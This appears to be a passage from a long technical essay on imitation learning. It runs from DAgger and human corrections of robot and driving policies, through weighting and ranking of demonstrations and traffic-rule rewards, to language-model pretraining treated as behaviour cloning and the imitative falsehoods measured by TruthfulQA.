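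Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, a human player demonstrated the steering, and the policy learned to steer from image features. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that played almost perfectly. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games. It also came close to the best published results at recognising written characters, a task in which each guess can depend on the previous one.

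### Labelling without the wheel

A planning program can label any number of situations equally well, but people find this hard. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that drivers rely on feedback from the car. When the policy is in control, turning the wheel has no effect, so drivers can't tell whether they have turned it too far.

Sharing control at random doesn't solve this. When Kelly and colleagues ran DAgger, they set the chance that the person's action took effect at 85% and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, so by the fifth round it was 44%. In a car controlled at ten actions a second, control would then switch between the person and the policy about five times a second. People experience this as a lag in the controls. They may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when steadying an aircraft, and the overcorrections become training data.

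Sharing control at random is also dangerous because it ignores what the policy is about to do. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) points out that plain DAgger lets the policy act on its turn even when the action it proposes is highly unsafe. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly from memory, so they may label the same situation differently the second time.

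HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over. The policy drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only their actions during the takeover enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with plain DAgger and behaviour cloning on a two-lane road, where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles. All three began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, and then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulated tests on eight obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. Plain DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had spoiled the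 labels, which fits the timing of the instability.

Their policy was a group of networks, and large differences between the networks' outputs were a warning sign that the situation was probably unfamiliar. The researchers recorded the size of these differences, or "doubt", at each takeover and used the average from the last quarter of the takeovers as the threshold above which a situation counted as risky.

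A drawback of takeover is that the policy gets no labels in situations that didn't worry the person. Kelly and colleagues warn that takeover doesn't suit tasks where people can't recognise danger and respond in time.

### Corrections on current robots

Human takeover is now a common way to improve large robot policies. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, used it to teach a two-armed robot to pull shirts, skirts, trousers and towels out of a basket and fold them. Of the 37 hours of folding data, shirts, the first garment, took 21.9 and towels, the last, took 3.0. The researchers attribute the drop partly to skills learned on the earlier garments. The finished policy succeeded in 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for π0 fine-tuned on folding, with 20 trials per garment. The two models also differed in design and earlier training, so it is hard to tell how much the corrections contributed.

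Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, give a more detailed comparison. Their robot had to flip books upright on a shelf and fit a belt around two pulleys. Instead of taking over, a person held a handle on the robot's arm and pushed while the policy kept running, so they could feel its motion and adjust it gently. A small added network then learned to apply similar adjustments to the policy's actions. The original policy had learned from 150 demonstrations, and each method of correction supplied 50 more episodes:

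| Use of the corrections | Success, books | Success, belt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 40% | 20% |
| Retrain on demonstrations and corrections | 38% | 25% |
| Fine-tune on corrections alone | 10% | 5% |
| Added network, corrections by takeover | 55% | 40% |
| Added network, corrections by pushing | 100% | 70% |

The retraining and fine-tuning rows are averages over several ways of collecting corrections. Fine-tuning on corrections alone made the robot perform worse than it did without them, probably because the corrections covered a very different range of situations from the demonstrations.

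The best results depend on force readings as well as gentle pushing. With force readings, the added network beat the best version without them by 45 percentage points on books and 20 on the belt. The researchers tried the network with and without the original policy's action as an input, and the table shows the better choice for each task. The other choice gave 75% on books and 25% on the belt. With only 20 trials per result, some of the differences may be due to chance.

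Repeated rounds of correction also backfired. Xu and colleagues trained the added network on 20 corrected episodes and then updated it after every ten more. The person had to push harder and harder, and the final policy failed every trial on the book task. Training once on all 50 episodes produced the 100% success rate in the table.

Repeated rounds of correction worked better in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Each round started again from the same public model and trained it on all the data collected so far, much as in DAgger. After training on 200 demonstrations, the robot, which has two hands with 20 joints each, passed a marker from one hand to the other in 10% of trials. Adding 50 corrections raised this to 65%, but another 50 raised it only to 70%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

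On all four tasks where operators could take over, corrections helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 corrections take 3.9 hours of operators' time and 100 demonstrations take 2.0, so comparing equal numbers of episodes favours corrections. Operators couldn't take over on a fifth task, rotating the marker within one hand, because they couldn't restore the marker's position at the moment of failure.

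According to Zhu and colleagues, π*0.6, a late-2025 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own runs and corrective human interventions. Training estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected and gives the policy this estimate as an input. The policy can then learn from poor actions, which plain cloning would copy.

Corrections also don't have to specify every movement. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user draws a line or a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction. One model turns this into a draft movement, and the robot's policy refines it. The researchers added the steered runs to the training data over two or three rounds. Across three tasks, the average success rate of the π0.5 policy rose by 15.5%, and the number of interventions per run fell from 2.86 to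 1.60. On a task of putting bread in a toaster, the average number of interventions across three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

### What corrections can teach

Correction can also teach a policy to stop relying on a misleading cue. In the brake-light example, the light was off in only five of the recorded images that showed a pedestrian, but it is off in every such image once the policy drives. A person who labels four seconds of these new images, at ten a second, supplies 40 examples of braking when the light is off.

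When a person takes over and brakes, the brake light comes on, so only the first image of the takeover shows a pedestrian with the light off. Having the person label the right action while the policy keeps driving is more informative, but outside a simulator nobody can let the car carry on towards the pedestrian. This method can also need many labels. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger, which labels this way, needed far more expert answers than a search aimed at identifying the misleading cue.

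The start of a correction can be especially informative for robots too. Xu and colleagues got better results when they sampled the first moments of a correction four times as often as the rest. When they also sampled the moments just before a correction at this higher rate, the success rate fell, because those moments mostly showed the policy's own mistakes.

When the demonstrator has information the policy lacks, correction can help, but choosing a different demonstrator may help more. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) trained policies to assign doctors to patients who arrived unpredictably, using optimisation programs as demonstrators. DAgger clearly improved on a single round of imitation mainly when the program knew in advance who would arrive. Programs without this knowledge produced good policies in one round,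 and the best policies came from programs that planned for several possible futures. This supports the radio-off remedy in the icy bridge example.

When a policy learns corrections by copying the actions, the improvement may not carry over to new scenes. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 learned from five to eight human corrections on each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Fine-tuning on the corrections improved success by 40% in the situations where people had given them, but the gain didn't extend to new starting positions for the objects or to a new kitchen.

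Bahety and colleagues had people explain each correction in words as well. A vision-language model turned the explanation into a rule about which movements to avoid and when, such as hitting a coffee machine's steam handle. The robot then used the rule to choose among the movements its policy proposed. After one correction about the steam handle, it avoided the handle in all ten new scenes tested. These tests were in simulation, where the result of each proposed movement could be predicted exactly.

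### When the corrector has the same habit

DAgger brings the policy closer to the behavior of whoever supplies the labels. A corrector who rolls through stop signs will label an empty junction with "keep rolling", and each round will add more examples of the violation. With human-gated correction, the same person will see nothing wrong and never take over, so the habit will stay as common as in the recordings.

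The usual signs of progress may not reveal this. Su and colleagues treat a falling rate of interventions as a sign that the robot needs less correction, but at the stop sign that rate would be zero from the start. Kelly and colleagues' doubt signal wouldn't help either, since networks trained on the same drivers would all predict the same rolling stop.

A corrector who always stops can remove the habit, but the numbers required are as large as they were for weighting the full stops. With 995 rolling stops in the data, it takes 991 corrections to make stopping the most common action, and 98,500 to make a sampling policy stop 99% of the time. This may also be why retraining on the demonstrations and corrections together helped Xu and colleagues so little, since the original demonstrations outnumbered the corrections by three to one.

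Engineers can give recent corrections more weight. Zhu and colleagues drew half of each training batch from the newest ones. If stop signs were equally common in both halves, this would raise the policy's chance of making a full stop to about 50%, even with few corrections. However, the policy might then memorise details of those few junctions. These corrections help only if the company first recognises rolling stops as a fault and tells its correctors to come to a full stop.

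### Faults that correctors add

A person who waits for an error before taking over has to undo it first, for instance by backing the robot's arm away and trying the grasp again. The policy may then learn to back away and retry even when nothing has gone wrong.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this fault in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. In one condition, operators watched the robot and took over when an error occurred or looked likely. In the other, they wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned path in the room, so they could step in earlier. The researchers trained policies on each kind of correction and counted unnecessary recovery motions. Over 120 successful runs each, policies trained on late corrections made 214 of these motions, compared with 21 for policies trained on early corrections.

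However, policies that made fewer needless motions didn't reliably succeed more often. The table shows success rates over 25 trials for policies trained on five correction episodes. Policies in the first three columns were trained with ordinary cloning. Those in the last column were also trained to prefer the person's action to the one the policy had planned at the same moment.

| Task | Late corrections | Early corrections | Three late, two early | Early, with rejected plans |
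|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 40% |

With cloning, the mixture did best on every task, perhaps because a robot that sometimes makes errors still needs examples of recovery. But when the researchers used the mixture with the method in the last column, the success rate fell to between 0% and 20%. Each trial accounts for four percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

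Practice may help people step in earlier. Zou and colleagues gave six new users a five-minute introduction to their steering system. These new users got the robot about as far through the bread task as experienced users did, but intervened more often. The experienced users knew how the policy tended to behave and could prevent failures instead of recovering from them.

The handover from the policy to a person can also introduce faults. When the person takes over suddenly, the force on the robot can jump, and the recording then includes movements that nobody intended. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the belt too hard.

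When an operator takes over a robot hand, their fingers may be open while the robot's are closed. The robot's fingers then jump to match, and the start of the "correction" may show the operator adjusting their pose instead of fixing the mistake. Zhu and colleagues reduce this by returning the robot to a point up to five seconds earlier, showing the operator both poses so they can align their hand, and then blending from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds.

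Even a corrected run that succeeds can be a poor example. Zou and colleagues found that successful steered runs sometimes included wobbles, repeated gripping and long detours. They trained one set of policies on 20 random successful runs and another on 20 that resembled the original demonstrations and didn't take too long. The policies trained on the selected runs did better on all three tasks, while the random runs made the robot's movements jerkier. Like Sojib and colleagues' filter, this selection method could discard complete stops as unusual.

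Correctors may also disagree about which way to pass a stationary car, which causes the same averaging problem as in the parked van example. MEGA-DAgger, a version of DAgger for several imperfect experts, filters out unsafe advice before training. How well this works depends on what counts as unsafe. A check for imminent collisions would reject a swerve towards the stationary car, but it would accept a rolling stop at an empty junction.

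## Selecting demonstrations and adding rules or rewards

If the drivers and the correctors all roll through stop signs, nothing in the company's data marks rolling as a fault, so the standard has to come from outside the data. The company can apply that standard by choosing which recordings the policy copies, or by applying rules and rewards to the policy's own actions.

### Weighting the recordings

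The first approach gives each demonstration a weight. Sojib and colleagues write the weighted form of behaviour cloning as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\sum_{(o,a)\in\tau_i}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

where τ_i is one of *N* demonstrations and w_i is its weight. A weight of 0 discards the demonstration.

In their filter, a demonstration's weight depends on how well it agrees with the majority. A network learns to copy the demonstrations while adjusting their weights. A demonstration adds to the loss if its actions, path or end point differ from the others', so training pushes its weight towards 0. The network could eliminate the loss by discarding every demonstration, so a penalty keeps the number retained near a figure the researchers choose.

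A demonstration with one mistake can still have usable parts, so a script splits each demonstration into segments at events such as the gripper opening. Each segment gets its own weight of 0 or 1, instead of the whole demonstration sharing the single weight w_i. The filter measures how far each segment is from the usual version of that step in the retained demonstrations and discards the most unusual segments.

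On the real robot, which had to put broccoli in a drawer and close it, the filter raised success on the whole task from 15% to 70%. Discarding whole demonstrations raised it to 45%. The source of the gain is unclear, because removing all the deliberately bad demonstrations had left success at 15%. In simulation, average success over four tasks was 73% with the filter, 65% without it and 71% when the researchers removed the demonstrations they knew to be bad.

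Users of the filter also have to choose how many segments to discard. On the nut task, discarding 40 gave better policies than discarding fewer or more. The filter can also flag a rare skill as an error. In one coffee-making demonstration, the measured deviation peaked as the robot nudged the pod upright, which is the sort of recovery a policy needs to learn.

Other methods judge a recording by its effect on the policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded action lowers the policy's error on a small set of demonstrations that show the desired behaviour, then keeps the demonstrations with the best totals. On real robots, this improved success by up to 30.0% over methods that compare only situations and actions. A person still has to decide which behaviour is desired, but only for the small set. The company could have a careful driver record 50 full stops, and the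 five full stops among the fleet's 1,000 approaches should then score well. But selection can't add more full stops to the fleet's data, so the company might do better to train on the 50 directly.

Demonstrations that look better to people don't always produce better policies. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that policies trained on demonstrations chosen by Cupid did better than those trained on other methods' choices, although Cupid's choices looked worse to people. Cupid selects demonstrations based on task success, so it would not reject a drive for a rolling stop if the car reached its destination.

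Poor demonstrations may still have some value, which *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) expresses relative to good ones, using operators from the robomimic study. For example, if a policy needs twice as many demonstrations from weak operators as from strong ones to do equally well, each weak demonstration is worth half a strong one. About 133 demonstrations from an even mixture should then match 100 strong ones, provided the values simply add up. If the policy needs more than that, mixing the two groups itself does some harm.

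### Ranking them to go beyond the best

A policy trained on weighted recordings still copies somebody. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called T-REX that can go further. It needs demonstrations in order from worst to best. A network learns a reward *r*(*s*) for each situation *s*, such that better demonstrations have higher totals. The probability it gives to demonstration *j* being better than demonstration *i* is

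$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}r(s)}$$

If the totals are 1 for *i* and 3 for *j*, the probability is 88%. Training maximizes this probability for pairs in which *j* actually ranks above *i*. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that maximizes the learned reward.

Suppose each recorded drive passes ten stop signs, and the drivers stop fully at no more than two of them. If someone ranks the drives by their number of full stops, a reward for stopping fits the ranking well. A policy trained on that reward could learn to stop at all ten signs, though no driver did.

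In the main Atari tests, the demonstrators were partly trained game-playing programs, and the ranking came from the games' own scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. Five of the results were:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The learned reward was sometimes wrong even when the score improved. In Pong, it favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, it matched the true score poorly, but the policy learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge, a method that no demonstration had shown.

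People can supply the ranking too. Online workers compared pairs of videos, and their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, did without a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that the noisier runs are worse. They also prove when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrator. If *V*\* is the best possible total reward and *V_D* the demonstrator's, it is sufficient that

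$$V^*-V_D>\varepsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε_r is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and ε_Φ measures how much the situations the new policy encounters differ from those the best policy encounters. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, if ε_r is 0.01, the demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by more than 2. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, provided the learned reward is accurate.

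At the stop sign, D-REX would probably learn the wrong reward, one that penalizes halting. A clone of the fleet's drivers rolls through smoothly, but with noise added it swerves, speeds up and occasionally halts. Halting would then be more common in the runs that D-REX ranks as worse.

### Critiques in words

A weight or a reward doesn't specify what was wrong with an action. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a short text to each recorded action, describing the task's progress, whether the action is good and how to adjust the movement. A small language model learns to predict these texts from the situation and the action. The policy then trains on expert demonstrations, with an extra penalty when the language model gives the expert's text a lower probability for the policy's action than for the expert's.

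Critiques raised the success rate of plain cloning from 34.4% to 47.2% on a task that involves pushing two blocks to their targets. A method that trains a classifier to recognise expert data and weights the recordings accordingly reached 26.0%. On a second task, putting a lid on a box, critiques raised the success rate from 54.8% to 80.4%. But simple category labels with the same three kinds of information reached 82.0%, so the wording may not have mattered there.

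The method normally needs a set of demonstrations known to be expert. In one test, the researchers instead used the labels to pick this set from mixed data, and only 33% of what they picked came from the expert. Success on the lid task was still 71.3% with critiques, compared with 50.0% for plain cloning and 34.7% for the classifier's weights.

The engineers judge quality, through a program they wrote to produce the texts from measurements such as the distance to an object. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the texts instead, its movement advice agreed with the program's only 18.8% of the time. Success on the lid task fell to 55.2%, about the same as when the program's texts were shuffled at random. For a critique of the stop sign case, an engineer would likewise have to write down that the car should stop, and that rule could also be used to score the policy's own actions.

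### A reward for not crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, added a simple reward to imitation of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term is behaviour cloning, and λ sets its weight. The reward *R* is zero while the car keeps at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and negative when it gets closer. The policy relies on both terms in familiar situations and mostly on the reward in unfamiliar ones.

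The researchers tested the policies in simulated ten-second drives and counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure. These results are for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of drives | Failures, all drives | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
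| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest drives, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. It had no such advantage across all drives, and it made less progress. A small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

The policy trained on reward alone sometimes slowed down in an intersection, and another car hit it from behind. The simulation exaggerates this danger, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't brake. But a policy that departs from normal driving can also surprise real drivers.

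This reward didn't include traffic rules, so nothing in it would discourage a rolling stop. The policy learned the rules only by imitation and sometimes ran a red light.

### The Highway Code as a reward

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into a reward. They first trained a small vision-language-action model by imitation on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. The demonstrator was a program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

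They then wrote three checks. The car's speed must suit the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. Its distance from the vehicle ahead must allow for the conditions. It must slow down for pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations, such as when someone is at a zebra crossing.

For each image, training works as follows:

1. A separate vision-language model reads the scene, noting for example whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is present.
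2. The policy proposes four slightly different actions.
3. A simple model of the car's motion predicts where each action would lead.
4. A logic program marks each check that applies as passed (+1) or failed (−1).
5. Training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely.

If *n* checks apply, *s_r* is the mark on check *r* and *n*_pass is the number passed, the reward for action *a* is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

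The last term penalises distance from the demonstrator's action, *a*\*. When only one check applies, the reward is 1.05 for passing and −1 for failing, a difference of 2.05. The throttle runs from 0 to 1, so changing it alone adds at most 1 to the imitation penalty. Complying with the rule therefore gives the higher total reward whenever changing the throttle is enough to comply. When three checks apply, failing one lowers the reward by only 0.68, and the penalty for a large departure from the demonstrator's action can exceed that.

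The best of three versions of this training gave these pass rates:

| Check | Imitation alone | With the rule reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Slowing for pedestrians | 0% | 100% |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

The first two rows make up a small part of the total, so imitation alone could score 92.9% without ever slowing for pedestrians as the rule required. Following distance improved by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Dagda and colleagues suggest it is harder because it depends on what other vehicles do.

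They take the icy-road result to show that the demonstrations didn't always comply. They may be right, and the program may also have ignored pedestrians waiting to cross. But the imitation-only model copied the program poorly. Its throttle was off by an average of 47% of the full range, compared with 19% after the rule training, so some violations could have been its own errors. The program's pass rate would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only the trained models. The recordings covered clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model may have labelled some wet roads as icy.

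The tests were also offline, so the policy predicted its next five actions for about 3,600 images but never drove. The same checks served as both the reward and the test metric, so a high score shows that the policy learned to pass the checks, not necessarily that it drives safely. If the vision-language model fails to detect a pedestrian, the check doesn't apply, and neither the reward nor the test registers a violation.

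The researchers left out one rule at a time to see what each contributed. Violations of the pedestrian rule rose from 0% to 6.1% when that rule was left out. They also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. The researchers conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour, but the effects don't seem that separate.

The most compliant version braked in 38.7% of its straight-driving decisions and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two versions. Some of that caution may be unnecessary, and the reward didn't include comfort or reaching the destination. None of the three checks covers stop signs, so a model could pass them all and still roll through stop signs.

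### Rules as extra teachers

A planner can also learn from rules without trial and error. In *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the car chooses from a fixed list of four-second paths. Before training, a program simulates every path in every recorded scene and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The network learns to predict these scores from camera images, along with how close each path is to the human driver's. When driving, it picks the path with the best weighted combination of these predictions.

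On the NAVSIM test, this planner stayed within the drivable area in 96.0% of cases, compared with 92.8% for Transfuser, an imitation-based planner with the same type of image network. The researchers then added scores for traffic lights, direction of travel, lane keeping and smoothness. The overall score on an extended test rose from 79.5 to 80.6, while progress fell from 80.4 to 79.2. Compliance with traffic lights was already 99.9%, so it had almost no room to improve. As in the Highway Code study, the test used the same scores that were used to teach the planner.

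Other recent methods avoid hand-labelling each scene. *DriveReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3.5, to judge whether possible paths run a red light or cross a solid line, then trains a reward model on the results. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) gives more weight to rare moments governed by traffic rules, which it identifies from what the human driver did next. It also trains the driving model to recognise traffic lights and stop lines, using the output of the car's existing perception software. That should help a car that fails to notice red lights, but the car still copies the human driver's actions, so it could learn to roll over a stop line that it recognises.

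### What the rules leave out

A written rule can be stricter than good driving requires. In *Hydra-MDP++*, a path passes the lane-keeping check only if it stays within half a metre of a lane's centre line throughout. A car that changes lanes fails, and so does one that moves further than that from the centre line to give a cyclist room.

*DriveJudge* (2026) gives some idea of how often rules penalize reasonable human driving. It collected 10,732 stretches of human driving that scored badly on standard rule-based measures and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. Of the 33,577 two-second windows in these stretches, 15.3% were classified as failures. Even if every failure came from a different stretch, more than half of the stretches contained none. However, the annotators have their own habits and may consider a rolling stop at an empty junction reasonable.

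Exceptions are one way to make rules less rigid. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) scored how far a car was from breaking each of three German motorway rules, since a yes-or-no score can't allow for a brief, reasonable deviation such as speeding up to avoid an obstacle. They also ranked the rules, so that the car may break a ban on overtaking if it must to keep a safe distance. But they left out some legal exceptions to the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, because their data lacked the road features those exceptions depend on.

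Rewarding only compliance can also make arriving less rewarding than continuing to drive. If a car earns one point for each second of legal driving, a two-minute trip earns 120 points and a four-minute trip over the same route earns 240. Huang and colleagues had a related problem, in which the estimated value of a situation fell as the car approached its destination because less time remained to collect rewards. They added a reward for progress. With such a reward, the penalty for rolling through a stop sign has to outweigh the benefit of saving time.

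Strict compliance can also conflict with how other drivers behave, as in the dispute over whether cars should follow the law or local custom. The company might let its car roll through a stop sign when the vehicle behind is too close to stop safely. Unless the company defines "too close" narrowly, the car could roll through at almost any busy junction, because another vehicle is usually close behind.

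## Human text as demonstration

Language models start out as behaviour cloners. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of human writing from the tokens before it. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text.

Suppose there are *n* documents, and document *i* opens with some text *x* and continues with *H* tokens, *a*₁ to *a_H*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the training objective as

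$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi\big(a_h^i\mid x^i,\,a_{1:h-1}^i\big)$$

Pretraining a language model on human text uses the same behaviour cloning objective as the car, with text in place of the view through the windscreen. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives the same equivalence. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the next stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, is also mostly imitation.

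The arithmetic of the stop-sign example therefore also applies to text. Suppose 100 writers complete the same sentence, 70 with a popular myth and 30 with the truth. If the model can't tell their passages apart, training moves the probability it gives the myth towards 0.7.

The guarantees carry over as well. Let *r* score a finished text between 0 and 1, for example 1 if everything in it is true. If one of the available models matches the human writers exactly, then

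$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-D$$

where *D* measures how far the model's texts differ from the writers' texts. With more documents, *D* shrinks, however long the texts are. But the writers' own average is the standard here, so a perfect imitation is exactly as truthful as they were.

No network can represent all the text on the internet exactly, so the length of a text can matter again. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the writers, but next-token prediction produces one whose squared distance is roughly ε²*H*, where *H* is the text's length in tokens. With ε² at 0.0001 and texts of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants. They also prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth. Another method does avoid it, but takes too much computation to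 be practical.

### Where text differs from driving

Imitation is easier for a language model than for a self-driving car in one respect. A car can skid, but the result of writing a word is certain because it only adds that word to the text.

A bigger difference is the number of demonstrators. Text comes from millions of authors, and a passage usually gives away a good deal about who is writing. Suppose 20% of programmers are careless and put a flaw in half of their functions, while the others put one in 5%. With nothing else to go on, the next function has a flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. Now suppose the file already contains three flawed functions. By Bayes' rule,

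$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{three flaws})=\frac{0.2\times0.5^3}{0.2\times0.5^3+0.8\times0.05^3}\approx 99.6\%$$

After three flawed functions, the chance of a flaw in the next one is almost 50%, compared with about 7% after three clean ones. A model that predicts well has to reproduce this pattern, so it learns to write carelessly when the surrounding text looks careless. The same calculation applies if the model wrote the three flawed functions itself, so its own output counts as evidence about the author, much as the slot-machine player mistook its own pulls for the demonstrator's.

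Human text also contains criticism of the behaviour it shows. A driving fleet's recordings of rolling stops come with no note that the manoeuvre is illegal, but a large collection of text includes the traffic code, crash reports, security advisories and articles debunking myths. A model trained on that text can learn a bad habit and also learn that people consider it bad. Whether its answer reflects the habit or the criticism depends on the context and on later training.

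Finally, text mostly describes what people do instead of recording it directly. People write about crashes and near misses but rarely about passing through a junction without incident, so a model trained on every published account of driving still wouldn't learn how often drivers stop. This matters less for faults that people commit in writing, such as false statements, insecure functions and flattering replies, because the text contains the faults themselves.

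These differences make it hard to prove that a model copied a fault. It may resemble people for other reasons, and some model biases are the opposite of human ones, like those of the language models that were least willing to stop a car for women. To show copying, researchers need evidence that the fault changes when the demonstrators do.

### False beliefs

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to superstition. They distinguish two reasons a model might give a false answer. One is that it has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643). The other is that the false answer is likely in the training text, as when the largest GPT-3 said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They call this second kind an imitative falsehood. A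 better imitator should make fewer errors of the first kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

The results fitted that prediction. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. All the models answered at a temperature of zero, so a misconception shared by most writers would tend to win, as in the vote among 100 people.

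The test was partly biased against the largest GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on that model and dropped those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the final questions. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which weren't used to select questions, showed a similar trend. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

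I think this is good but indirect evidence of copying, because it is based on the pattern of errors across models rather than a count of how often each myth occurs in their training text.

The trend did not last. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025, introduced a version of the test in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. The post describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, as close to human level. The highest scorers were now often the most capable models. The post attributes much of this change to post-training aimed at truthfulness, since models with only pretraining scored well below chat models of similar general ability.

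However, pretrained models also seem to have improved with size, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the copying account. One possible reason is that larger models are better at recognising questions about well-known myths, and much of the text around such questions was written to correct the myths. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

The scores may also make the models look better than they are, because the answer choices contain shortcuts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's makers doubted that models had exploited this, because nearly all of them did better with two choices than with several. But according to *Judging by the Cover*, six surface cues, including an answer's length and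 whether it opens with a negation, help separate true answers from false ones in the two-choice version too.

A preference for what sounds true can also appear and disappear during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. These examples fit "say what is true" and "say what sounds true" equally well. They then tested the models on claims like "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true but sounds false. The models switched back and forth between the two rules as pretraining went on.

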